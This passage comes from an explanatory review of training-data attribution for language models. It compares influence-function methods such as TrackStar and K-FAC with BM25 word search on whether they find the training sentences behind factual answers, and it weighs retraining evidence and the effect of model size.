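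Accuracy fell only slightly, from 18.8% to 15.1% for the main corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for a corpus of Wikipedia articles. In the Wikipedia experiment, the filtered model lost 261 facts but gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to interference between answers. For example, if the filter removes "Warsaw", it no longer competes with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. They also trained each model only once and shuffled the data differently, so some gains may be noise. Either way, some of the 261 losses probably had little to do with the removed sentences, so those sentences are a doubtful standard for testing the scores.

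In the main corpus, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities of a fact, and in Wikipedia at most 26% did. These rates are still far above chance, because sentences that name both entities of a given fact are very rare among the 5 million or more candidates.

With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences named both entities and 66% named only one. Other top sentences contained a phrase such as "capital of" with a different answer or with neither entity. A sentence that mentions only France can make "France" a more likely answer to many questions, so it may actually influence a correct answer without supporting the fact. Scaling the gradients to unit length may also have contributed to these results.

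### Texts that state a fact

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar in two ways to distinguish passages that influence a model's answer from passages that state it. First, they checked whether the passages each method retrieved for a factual query stated the answer. Then they trained the already trained model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. BM25 found more passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability more.

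This second test favours gradient methods because, for a small enough step, the rise in probability depends mainly on the dot product of the two gradients, which is closely related to TrackStar's score. BM25 uses no information about the model. The test also measures the effect of seeing a passage once more at the end of training, rather than the effect of never having seen it. But it shows that a passage needn't state a fact to make the model more likely to produce that fact.

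Word search has an advantage when the query and the training text use the same words. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it didn't already know, written from templates. BM25, a word-search method, found the sentences that stated these facts better than TracIn did, even though the model had just trained on them. But templates make word search unusually easy. To reduce this advantage, Jiao and colleagues paraphrased texts in their benchmark so that shared words no longer identify the right ones.

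Someone who wants a source for a claim needs passages that state it, and BM25 finds these with far less computation than influence functions. But these passages may not explain why the model makes the claim. Ruis and colleagues likewise often failed to find the answer to a factual query among the documents most influential for that query.

### How much the negative results count

A top-ranked text that lacks the expected property may still have influenced the model. Dai and colleagues' retraining experiments showed this for grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues got results that fit this finding, but they didn't retrain without the high-ranking sentences that named only one entity. One could retrain once without those sentences and once without an equal number of lower-ranked sentences that mention the same entity equally often. If the model lost the fact only in the first run, the high-ranking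 sentences would be real indirect evidence for it. Without such a test, one can attribute almost any irrelevant-looking result to indirect influence.

Influence functions can be fairly compared with baselines such as BM25 on some tasks, even though they have different purposes. BM25 gives the same ranking for every model, so it can't explain why two models trained on the same text behave differently. But when the task is to find harmful examples, a method that finds more of them is better, whatever the theory behind it. Researchers can also test a baseline's ranking by retraining. In Li and colleagues' experiments, activation similarity did better than influence on two of the three data sets used for retraining. Influence did better than BM25 in Dai and colleagues' grammar experiments.

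Model size also matters. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model had 356 million parameters, and Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential texts became more abstract as models grew. Chang and colleagues found that in larger models trained on more text, a text's influence agreed more closely with whether it stated the relevant fact. But small size can't explain Li and colleagues' negative results, which came from models with 7 billion parameters. Those models learned the tested behaviour from at most about a thousand fine-tuning examples, with most weights frozen, so the results are weak evidence about attribution across a whole pretraining corpus.
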